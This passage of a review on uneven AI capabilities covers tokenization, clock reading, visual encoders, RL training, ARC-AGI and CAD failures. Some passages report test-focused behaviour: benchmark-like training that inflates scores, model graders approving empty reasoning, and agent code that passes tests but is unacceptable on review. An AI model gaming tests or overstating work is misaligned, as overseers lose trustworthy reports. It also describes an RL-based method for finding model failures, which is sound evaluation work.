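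The remaining blunders seem to come mostly from products built to answer quickly. Divya (2026), in *Google’s AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*, reports that in May 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found an "f" in "Google". An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode in the "seventeen" video ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. It can pass questions to a stronger model but did not in that conversation, even when the user objected. This is a problem for users because the same product can give them a strong model for one question and a weak one for the next.

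### 9.11 and 9.9

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also gives tokenization as the cause when models claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". If a model compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will wrongly conclude that 9.11 is larger, because 11 is larger than 9. The explanation is plausible, but the review offers no experiment to support it.

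Models might also judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 because of a shortcut like those in the previous section. The training text contains both orders, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and numbered chapters. Testing models whose tokenizers split every number into single digits could separate this explanation from tokenization. These models would compare a 1 with a 9 after the decimal point, so they should make the error much less often if tokenization is the cause.

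*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) looked for the cause of a similar error inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that wrongly compared 9.8 and 9.11. The paper's main hypothesis is that the error depends on the prompt's format. It contrasts the plain question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" with the same question after the label "Q:". The label doesn't change the numbers, so they should be split into the same tokens in both prompts. If the format decides whether the answer is right, the way the numbers are split is not enough on its own to cause the error.

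The paper also lists features, which are patterns of internal activity that a second network picks out. Their descriptions, such as "length confusion" and "format-biased", are interpretations, and a feature can be active during an error without causing it. The experiments that change the model's activity directly are better evidence of a cause, but they involve one small model, and other models may make the same error for a different reason.

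A model that reasons can avoid the problem by writing 9.9 as 9.90 before it compares the digits. The evidence about causes comes from older models, so it is hard to say how often flagship models still get this wrong.

### How a picture becomes vectors

Companies publish little about how their flagship models process images, but open-weight models mostly follow the same steps. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, is a list of 768 numbers. The model uses a table of learned weights to turn this list into a vector. A neural network called the image encoder receives the vectors, along with each patch's place in the grid, and combines information from different patches. Many models then merge each group of four neighbouring vectors into one. The language model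 receives the resulting vectors much as it receives text tokens. With 16-pixel patches, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 4,096 patches and, after merging, 1,024 vectors.

Cutting up the picture doesn't have to lose any information, since a vector can have more than 768 entries. Resizing loses fine detail, and the encoder can too, depending on what it has learned to keep. Developers have trained many encoders to match pictures with their captions. "A clock on a station wall" is a correct caption at any time of day, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve the angle of the hands.

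Suppose a clock is 100 pixels wide after resizing, with a minute hand 40 pixels long. In one minute the hand turns six degrees and its tip moves about four pixels, a quarter of a patch's width. The tip of an hour hand 25 pixels long moves about a fifth of a pixel. The hands also cross several patches, so the network has to combine the line fragments in each patch to get an exact angle.

Counting is difficult for a related reason. No single patch contains the number of mugs on a table. One mug may span four patches, while two small ones may share a patch, so the network has to determine which fragments belong together. Exact positions can be lost because the grid gives only the location of each patch. The rest of the vector has to preserve the position of an edge within the patch, which also matters when a model reads an engineering drawing.

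### Reading clocks

ClockBench tests whether models can read analog clocks. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to decide whether a clock shows a valid time and, if so, report the hours and minutes, plus any seconds and date shown. It then has to add or subtract some time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time from New York to other cities.

According to R&D World, the best model in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) gives 50.6% and identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The half-point difference is unimportant because the 95% margin of error around 50% is about seven points either way on a test of 180 clocks, a size that fits every model's score on an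 older ClockBench leaderboard. The best score on that leaderboard was 39.4%, from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct.

These scores are from spring 2026 or earlier, and the newest flagship models may well do better. According to The Decoder, when models read a clock correctly, they almost always got the benchmark's follow-up calculations right too, so the error was in reading the picture.

ClockBench uses clocks designed for the test, which could be unusually hard to read. But Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Time to Get It Right* that models also read clocks in real-world scenes worse than their results on other visual tasks would suggest.

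### An automated search for failures

People choose the tasks in most visual benchmarks, so these benchmarks mainly reveal weaknesses that people thought to test for. Jain, Yang and colleagues automated the search in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (April 2026). One model, the questioner, writes questions about a photograph, and the model under test answers them. A third model, the verifier, checks that each question is clear and answerable from the photograph, and that the answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards the questioner for valid questions that produce errors, with a bonus for variety.

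The search used 1,000 everyday photographs. The share of the questioner's valid questions that produced errors in the smallest model rose from 32% before training to 48% after. Without the bonus for variety, the error rate reached 67%, but the questions mostly followed a few templates, such as those beginning with "How many", so the bonus was necessary. Counting questions apparently produced errors so reliably that the questioner could succeed with little search for other weaknesses.

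Jain and colleagues sorted the questions by the skill they required and compared error rates across three models:

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Reading text | 55.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Comparing parts | 55.7% | 30.4% | 22.2% |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
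| Spotting small differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |

Signs, logos and text stayed hard for all three models. These are often small in everyday photographs, so lost detail is a plausible cause, though the study did not test this. The largest model was much better at spotting small differences and judging which objects are next to each other, so not every visual weakness is permanent. That model belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so its size may not explain the improvement.

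The questioner learned to make its questions difficult, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary ones. They also depend on how strong the questioner is. With a stronger one, the largest model's error rate on recognising parts of a screen interface rose from 23.5% to 50.0%. Human judges agreed with the automatic evaluation of right and wrong answers only 75% of the time. The study gives no human error rate, and some of the questions would make people hesitate too, such as one that asks for the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. All three models are small, so skills that stayed hard for them might be easy for a flagship model.

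### Missing or unused information

Extra reasoning usually helps more with letters than with pictures. One explanation is that it can't recover what the encoder never passed on. Let X be the picture, V the vectors that the language model receives, and T the text it writes. Without tools, T depends on the picture only through V, so

I(X; T) ≤ I(X; V)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a clock at 10:08 and the same clock at 10:09 produce the same vectors, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart. Letters are different because the tokens determine the spelling completely. A model that has learned the spelling can write it out and count.

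This explanation fits the results on Humanity's First Exam, where most errors were visual and reasoning helped less with pictures than with text. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles, where tools helped much more than extra reasoning. Code that analyses the image works from the original pixels, so it can supply information that V lacks. But code can also count and trace lines more exactly than the model, which would help even if V were complete.

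Models can fail a task even when the tokens they receive contain all the information needed. Larni and colleagues asked models for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded only 6.75% of the time, even with reasoning. To count that far, a model would have to spell out hundreds or thousands of characters. Reasoning can also lower accuracy. Switching it on reduced Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%.

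The rival explanation is that V contains the information but the language model doesn't use it. This also predicts that reasoning will help little with pictures, because a model that can't extract an angle from V can't write it down. Both explanations are therefore consistent with the weak effect of reasoning, and researchers have to look inside the models to distinguish them.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found signs that models with 2 to 9 billion weights have information about letters that they don't use (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*). When the models had to answer immediately how many times a letter occurred in a word, they did little better than guessing among one, two and three. Yet probes recovered the right count over 80% of the time from the models' activity at the end of the word. In the last layers, the probability shifted towards a default answer, which for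 Qwen2.5-3B was always "1".

That 80% may overstate what the models encode. Datta and colleagues did not control for what a probe could infer from simpler properties of the word, such as its length, since a long word is more likely to contain a letter twice. When Acharya and colleagues added such controls, their own probes for counts did no better than the controls until they chose words for which these properties did not predict the count.

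Even a very accurate probe doesn't prove that the model could use the information. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods of correcting a language model's errors in a safety-critical task by changing its internal activity. None corrected the errors reliably, although the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

For pictures, the evidence is mixed on whether the information a model needs is missing from its input. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, turned into nearly identical vectors. Models often failed simple questions about the differences, such as which way an animal was facing. This supports the view that the information was missing. However, the search compared one summary vector for each picture, and the vectors for individual patches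 may still have differed.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of open-weight models with results read directly from the same models' image encoders. On tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, the encoders did much better than the complete models, some of which scored close to chance. The language models received the information needed for these tasks but did not use it.

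The clock scores suggest that some of those errors are also of this kind. Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% on ClockBench in its Instruct version, which answers directly, but only 14.4% in its Thinking version, which reasons first. The difference is 45 of the test's 180 clocks. If the two versions have similar encoders, as their shared name and size suggest, the Thinking version probably received enough information to read many of the clocks it got wrong. GPT-5.4 later took first place at high reasoning effort, so reasoning does not always make clock reading worse.

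## Training on checkable answers, and whether the gaps close

Models learned to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which directly strengthens only skills whose results a program can check. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, say eight, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt gets both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. With a 1% chance, this happens only 8% of the time, so learning from hard problems takes a very large number of attempts.

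Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* describes such training as practice. It works if the model can start the task afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. A mathematics problem with a known answer and a programming task with a test suite meet all three conditions. A business strategy meets none of them, because it takes years to play out, nobody can rerun those years, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. A chemistry experiment may have a clear result, but repeating it is slow because someone has to clean the glassware before each new attempt.

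Karpathy concludes that models improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers, possibly surpassing the best experts, while their progress on other tasks depends on imitation or on what carries over from other training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) adds that training on checkable answers used much of the computing power originally meant for learning from text. He says models stayed about the same size in 2025 and made most of their progress through longer reinforcement learning. If he is right, that year's progress should have been unusually concentrated in mathematics and code.

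Even programming includes skills that no test suite rewards. In the talk behind *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) complains that models write code that works but is bloated and brittle. He repeatedly asked one to simplify a small program of his and it couldn't, which he attributes to a missing or inadequate reward for elegance. He also describes an app whose users logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. The coding agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so a customer who used a different address for each might never have received what they paid for. A test that used the same address for both would have passed.

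Some tasks are easier to check than others, and Karpathy thinks that even writing could be graded by a panel of language models. But the panel's grading errors would carry over into the rewards, and Sun and colleagues found that models often approve empty reasoning if the final answer is right. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* mentions rumours in summer 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for every kind of task. Nothing concrete had come of the rumours by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4.

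### What developers choose to train

Checkability can't fully explain uneven capability, because many of the elementary tasks that models fail have answers that are easy to check. A program can draw a million clock faces and grade every answer, yet the best model in Stanford's report read only about half of the clocks correctly. The number of r's in "cranberry" is even easier to check. Lost visual detail and tokenization explain some of these failures, but developers may also have had little reason to train on such tasks.

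By 2026 Karpathy had expanded his account, describing the pattern as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". AI companies build more practice tasks for skills that earn money, such as programming. His example of the effect of data is the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He thinks this happened because someone at OpenAI decided to add many chess games to the training text, not because of general progress, as some people assumed. An appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's training text included games by players with a rating of at least 1,800. The improvement came from text the model learned to predict, so developers can create peaks in ability without any automatic reward.

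The published summary of the talk, which an AI model wrote, expresses the idea as a rough formula in which a capability peak is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Nobody has measured these four quantities. "Labs care" is also hard to test, because companies don't publish lists of their training tasks. Whether or not a skill improves, one can always explain the result afterwards by whether a company cared about it.

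Companies focus this training on benchmarks more than on most tasks, because they advertise their benchmark scores and the answers are already checkable. Karpathy says that teams inevitably build practice tasks very similar to the benchmarks, and that this is why he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. A model can be trained for a benchmark in this way without ever having seen its questions.

### Sutskever's claim about generalization

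Concentrated training would matter less if practice at one task improved the others. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He described a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

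Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the student who practised less to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. Like Karpathy, Sutskever suspects that developers take inspiration from benchmarks when they choose what to train. Together with poor generalization, this could explain why models do so well on tests and less well at work.

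One objection is that people only seem to learn better because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, and that head start may explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. His inference is plausible but uncertain, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning. He offers no experiment to support it, and he declined to describe the principle he thinks current training lacks.

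His claim also combines three differences: models need far more examples than people do, they often need a purpose-built reward for a skill that a junior researcher would pick up by watching a mentor, and what they learn is more fragile. Only the fragility bears directly on why models get different results on near-identical tasks. A model that needed a million examples to learn a skill and then applied it everywhere would learn inefficiently, but its abilities would not be jagged.

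### Progress in different domains

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons on existing benchmarks. In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, leading models had horizons of about 50 minutes to a few hours, and these doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

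A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, computer use was about two years behind programming, and the lag was steady. The horizon lengths are out of date, since METR put the software horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026.

These results only partly fit Karpathy's account. Driving is physical and improved slowly, as he would expect. But the computer-use benchmarks are marked automatically, as mathematics contests are, and models were still far behind on them. Poor vision may be the reason, because the model has to navigate a screen. We can also learn little about taste or judgement from the comparison, because METR could only use tasks that already had a score.

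A smaller METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), is closer to a direct test, because METR judged the same work in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers also reviewed the code by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without further work. Typical problems were missing tests and poor code quality. One would expect this result if training rewards code for passing tests and little else, but also if good code is harder to write than code that works. Eighteen attempts by an early-2025 model can't distinguish between these explanations.

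### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other kinds of task. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its results in other domains, while training it to imitate written solutions often damaged its other abilities. Training on a narrow subject can therefore improve a model more broadly, and rewarding checkable answers may do this better than imitation does.

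Reinforcement learning in one domain improves some outside skills more than others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other domains, but they mostly needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers suggest this is because the models' original training text contains far more mathematics, code and science. If that is right, transfer mostly benefits skills that are already strong, so it could raise average performance while widening the gaps between skills.

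There is also some doubt about whether this training adds new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after it. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (pass@1), but the original models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts. In these cases, training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but had slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. That makes results more consistent between attempts without closing gaps between tasks. However, in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that much longer training produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved.

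All of these experiments used fairly small open models, and nearly all of the test questions had checkable answers. They are good evidence that gains can transfer from one checkable task to another. They don't settle whether a model trained on theorems also becomes a better judge of business plans. That skill is hard both to train and to study because nobody has a reliable way to mark a model's judgment of a plan.

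### A theory of a limited training budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, describe training as a limited budget that capabilities share unequally. Each training step changes the model's weights in some direction, g. For each capability i there is also a direction, ∇Cᵢ, that would improve it fastest. The capability's share of the step depends on how closely the two directions line up:

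Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

The shares add up to 1, so if the total amount of training is fixed and mathematics gets a larger share, less remains for everything else. Jaggedness in this theory is the variance of the gains across capabilities, so it involves no comparison with people, unlike the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues.

Shu and Wei point out that the trade-off holds only if improving one capability doesn't improve others. If the directions that improve mathematics and programming are similar, a step that improves one also improves the other. The transfer experiments suggest that this happens often.

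The theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Shu and Wei assume that no training step makes any capability worse, and that each capability's gain is proportional to its share of the training, within fixed limits. They conclude that unequal shares must lead to unequal gains, but their limits are too loose to guarantee this. Suppose mathematics gets two units of training and writing gets one, and each unit can yield a gain of anything from 1 to 2. If mathematics gains 1 per unit and writing gains 2, both gain 2 in total despite the unequal training. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that a unit of training yields the same gain for every capability.

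The paper contains a small algebraic example but no experiments. It does make testable predictions, such as that the concentration of updates early in training will predict later unevenness better than model size does. Until someone tests them, the theory is a precise version of Karpathy's idea but adds no evidence for it.

### The dispute over whether unevenness will last

Tomas Pueyo expects the gaps to stop mattering, according to Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. Human ability is mostly fixed and AI is improving quickly, so an AI could remain relatively bad at running a vending machine and still become better at it than any person. METR's figures for computer use show how this could happen. A skill that always lags programming by two years still reaches any fixed human level two years after programming does. The fall in the jaggedness index between two Gemini models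 also supports this view, although it is based on only two tests.

Pueyo's argument holds only if every relevant skill keeps improving. Mollick doubts that this will happen, because models don't permanently retain what they learn from new tasks, and this kind of memory has hardly improved. If memory proves hard to fix, models could be far better than people at some things and still unable to do many ordinary jobs.

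He also argues that a single weak step can keep a model from doing a whole job reliably. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each of nine steps right but only a 50% chance on the tenth. It finishes the job correctly 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps raises this only to 50%, while bringing the weak one up to 99% raises it to 90%. Better scores on most benchmarks could therefore make very little difference in practice until the weak step improves, and then the job could suddenly become possible to automate.

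Mollick gives the example of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve of them in two days, work that would normally take about twelve work-years. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, yet the process still needed a human expert. If these tasks took even 1% of the twelve work-years, they would keep one person busy for about six weeks.

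Some of the obstacles on Mollick's list would slow economic change even if a model were better than people at everything, so they aren't reasons to expect jagged models. Clinical trials take time because patients have to take a drug and doctors have to wait to see its effects, and American regulators require human review.

Mollick expects companies to try to fix whichever weakness is holding up the most work. He calls such weaknesses "reverse salients", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. His example is presentation slides. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to write code to produce each slide, and the results were dull. When Google released an image generator that could draw legible text, its NotebookLM product could make each slide as a single picture. Mollick and Pueyo both expect many current gaps to close, and disagree mainly about whether new ones will keep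 replacing them.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives several reasons to expect unevenness to last. One is Karpathy's point that some results are hard to check. Another is that much of the information a job requires is hard to put into a prompt. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase as text, but Toner's colleague who manages their research centre's finances has to use several awkward websites, notice which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception.

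Toner also distinguishes cooperative settings, such as assisting a scientist, from hostile ones, such as military use, where an enemy has reason to mislead the AI. Physical work is another source of unevenness, and it affects even jobs that look purely mental. Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments involve building parts, finding out why they don't work and rebuilding them. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, which would count as remote work, but the advice would draw on decades in a laboratory.

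Not all of Toner's examples show differences in ability. A person who had never seen the finance websites would also fail at that job, and a model with full access to them might do it well. Her examples are better evidence that the uses of AI will spread unevenly than that a model's abilities will stay uneven. She does not predict slow progress, and she thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most things or everything. In the meantime, she thinks the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal.

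Two common replies to Toner's view are that companies will build AI workers that can replace any remote employee, and that AI will automate AI research and use it to remove its own weaknesses. Toner grants that these predictions may be right. Automated research would most easily fix the weaknesses it could measure, so it might close the checkable gaps first and the others later.

### Gaps that closed

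The ARC-AGI puzzles show how quickly a gap can close. In May 2025, leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles in earlier sections. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scoring 95%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best leading model scored 0.5% at launch. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

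Astra got that score on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software it uses to connect every company's models to the games. On the same day the foundation, which runs the tests, also reported 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. More than a third of the maximum score therefore depended on software around the model. Mollick's worry about memory may be partly justified even here, but the result also shows that developers can work around a weakness without removing it from the model.

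These rapid gains show that the puzzles are not beyond language models. They are weaker evidence against Toner, because the puzzles present none of the obstacles she describes. A program can mark every answer, the game contains everything the player needs, nobody is trying to deceive the model, and there is nothing to build. Karpathy's account also predicts that models will quickly master such a test once companies care about it, and companies had strong reason to care about ARC, one of the best-known tests of what models could not do.

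There is some evidence that models had practised on the puzzles. In its analysis of the 2025 results, the ARC Prize Foundation noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have learned the code in training. Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 0.37% on the new games a few weeks later. If its gains on the puzzles had come from a broad ability to work out unfamiliar rules, it would probably have done better on the games. This inference is limited because the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles don't.

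Other evidence points to a broader improvement. The foundation keeps the scored puzzles and games unpublished, so a model can't repeat answers it has seen. A model also has to infer the rules, which differ for each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% on the games in July, so progress was not confined to one company. But unpublished questions rule out only memorised answers. A company could still train a model on thousands of similar games it made itself, and two companies could do so at the same time.

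Melanie Mitchell's Yale Review essay describes several checks for telling real ability from test performance. One is to compare a model's performance on questions published before and after its training data ends. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 cutoff and much worse on later ones, so Mitchell concludes that it had probably seen the earlier ones. Another is to look at how a system gets its answers. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was highly accurate, but it had partly learned to look for a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions.

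Neither check would catch a model that had practised on similar puzzles and learned a sound method that works only on puzzles of that kind. To detect this, researchers need to test related tasks that nobody has publicised. A general improvement in working out rules should raise scores on those tasks too, while targeted practice should mainly raise scores on the famous test. Counting objects, at which Astra still does worse than people, is not a fair comparison because that test uses images, while ARC grids are usually given to the model as rows of digits. Better candidates would be puzzles whose rules must be worked out from strings of letters, or from the behaviour of an invented machine that the model can interact with only through text.

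The most direct experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with ARC-like tasks and once without, and compare the scores. If the model trained without them did nearly as well, the improvement would be general. For a flagship model, only its developer could run this experiment, because outsiders have neither the computing power nor the list of training tasks.

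## A worked case: parts that face the wrong way in 3D design

Karpathy's account suggests that language models should be good at mechanical design, because software can measure a finished part exactly and check whether it is right. Leading models now write design programs that run, but the resulting parts can contain errors that anyone would notice on a screen, such as a missing hole or a cap that faces sideways.

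In computer-aided design, or CAD, a language model usually makes a part by writing a program. A library such as CadQuery lets Python code build the part in steps, for instance by drawing a circle, pulling it into a cylinder and cutting the cylinder out of a block. Software called a geometry kernel carries out the steps and produces an exact solid. An engineer at a screen sees the part after every step, but a model that writes the whole program at once gets no feedback on the shape unless someone runs the code and sends back a picture or measurements.

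### A hole that misses

Each point in a 3D design has three coordinates, measured along the x, y and z axes from the origin, where the axes meet. To make a solid, a program picks a flat surface called a workplane, draws an outline on it and extrudes the outline, pulling it out of the plane to give it thickness. The extrusion follows the plane's normal, an arrow at right angles to the surface. Any plane has two such arrows, one on each side, so the library needs a convention for choosing between them.

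CadQuery follows the right-hand rule. If the fingers of the right hand curl from the plane's first axis towards its second, the thumb gives the normal. In mathematical terms, the normal is the cross product of the two axes:

XY: x × y = +z

YZ: y × z = +x

XZ: x × z = −y

The three names look alike, but "XY" and "YZ" face the positive direction of the remaining axis, while "XZ" faces negative y. "ZX" is the same plane as "XZ" with its axes in the other order, and it faces positive y.

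Suppose an arm lies between y = 0 and y = 10 mm and needs a hole of 3 mm radius for an axle. A program draws the circle on "XZ", extrudes it by 10 mm and subtracts the resulting cylinder from the arm. The cylinder runs from y = 0 to y = −10, so it touches the arm's surface but doesn't enter it. Subtracting a shape that doesn't overlap the arm is allowed, so the code runs without an error. The hole should have removed π × 3² × 10, or about 283 cubic millimetres, but the arm's volume stays the same. Extruding by −10 instead, or starting from "ZX", would put the hole in the right place.

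A person looking at the part would immediately see that the hole was missing, but a model that is told only that its code ran gets no sign of the error.

Dong, Zou and colleagues (2026) call this error the "phantom bore" in *ASSEMCAD*. They built a system that turns written descriptions into multi-part assemblies, and they list the error among five recurring failures. When the parts are assembled, the axle passes through solid material, and the overlap has the volume of the missing hole. Their system checks for the hole by testing points in the geometry. Points along the hole's centre line must be empty, and at least one point in a ring around that line must lie in material.

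Another failure on the list also comes from a direction that the library chooses. The library sets the sideways axes on a slanted face itself, so a part may shift the wrong way along the face. The remaining three failures have different causes. Joining two blocks that only touch can leave loose pieces instead of one part. Several parts can end up in the same place if the program attaches them all to one point without an offset. A model can also choose the wrong kind of component, so that the geometry is correct but the mechanism can't work. The list has no counts, so it shows that these errors recur but not how common they are.

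### The right shape on the wrong plane

A larger study, *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows how a whole part can face the wrong way. It includes 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and brackets. In one test, a model receives four views of a part and instructions to write a program that reproduces it in exactly the same orientation.

One of the parts was a bearing retainer cap, a cover that holds a bearing in place. The model reproduced several of its details but extruded it from the XY plane instead of the XZ plane. Zhang and colleagues report that this error is common for parts built on the XZ or YZ plane.

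The main score for this test is the volume that the model's part and the correct part share, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. It is very sensitive to orientation. For example, the correct part might be a square plate, 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick, lying flat. If the model produces an identical plate with the same centre but stands it on edge, the two plates share 10,000 of the 190,000 cubic millimetres they fill between them, and the score is about 0.05.

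To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues also calculated a second score. They turned the model's part into each of the 24 orientations that a cube can take on a table and kept the best result. A part with the wrong shape should gain little from this, while a good part on the wrong plane should gain a lot. They compared the two scores for 164 parts by GPT-4o:

| Plane of the correct part | Number of parts | Average gain from rotation |
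|---|---|---|
| XY | 70 | 0.046 |
| XZ | 40 | 0.231 |
| YZ | 54 | 0.214 |

Choosing the best of 24 results can only raise a score, so we should expect some gain for every plane. But the gains for XZ and YZ are four to five times as large as for XY. This is good evidence that GPT-4o often made roughly the right shape in the wrong orientation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models favour XY because people usually begin a design on that plane, both in online examples and in manufacturing. The study doesn't break down these gains by plane for newer models.

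The reversed direction of "XZ" can't explain this result by itself. "YZ" faces the positive direction, as "XY" does, yet its gain is nearly as large as that of "XZ". The comparison would also miss many sign errors, because the scoring software centres each part before it measures the overlap. A plain block extruded towards negative y instead of positive y would end up in the same place. The sign matters when a program combines several pieces, as with the arm and its hole.

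### Reading a part from pictures and from code

Zhang and colleagues also asked models 2,400 numerical questions about parts, such as how many teeth a gear has or how large one diameter is relative to another. They asked each question twice, once with pictures of the part and once with its code. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.7% right from the pictures, the best result of any model, and 83.6% from the code. The score with a blank picture was still 37.5%, because some answers are easy to guess.

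Models do worse with pictures than with code partly because of the lost visual detail described in an earlier section. The comparison is also unfair, because code often contains the answer as a number and a model may only have to find the right line.

The questions about spatial relations are more relevant to a model that designs without seeing the result, since it has to work out from code where everything will be. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.7% on these questions with code and 68.8% with pictures, while GPT-5.3 scored 73.1% with code and 54.8% with pictures. A model that has the exact program may therefore still not know what the part looks like, and models differ a good deal in how well they can work it out.

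Editing an existing program is easier when the instruction is explicit. When instructions stated the change in words, such as increasing a radius from 4.5 to 5.85, GPT-5.3 with reasoning covered an average of 86.5% of the distance between the original part and the requested one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the words with pictures of the target, scores fell sharply for all four OpenAI models they tested. A picture can show that a hole has become larger, but it doesn't give the new diameter.

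Some failed edits, like the phantom bore, change nothing. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the original program unchanged in 49% of its failures. Other failures come from conventions such as the order of a command's inputs. GPT-4o sometimes swapped the axis and the centre in CadQuery's rotation command. The code still runs, but the part turns about the wrong line.

### Assemblies that run but do not fit

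A part can be correct by itself and still not work with the parts around it. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 designs for objects such as chairs, tables and card holders. For each design, the model received a written description and a list of the components and their connections. It then wrote one program, with no chance to see the result and correct it.

| Model | Programs that ran | Designs that passed every check |
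|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Astra wrote a working program for 105 of the designs, but only 61 passed every check. It usually produced the right components and connected the right pairs, but it scored lower, at 74%, on the type of connection, such as whether two pieces interlock. In the last check, another AI model judges from drawings whether the object would serve its purpose, so the figures for passing every check are less exact than those for running code.

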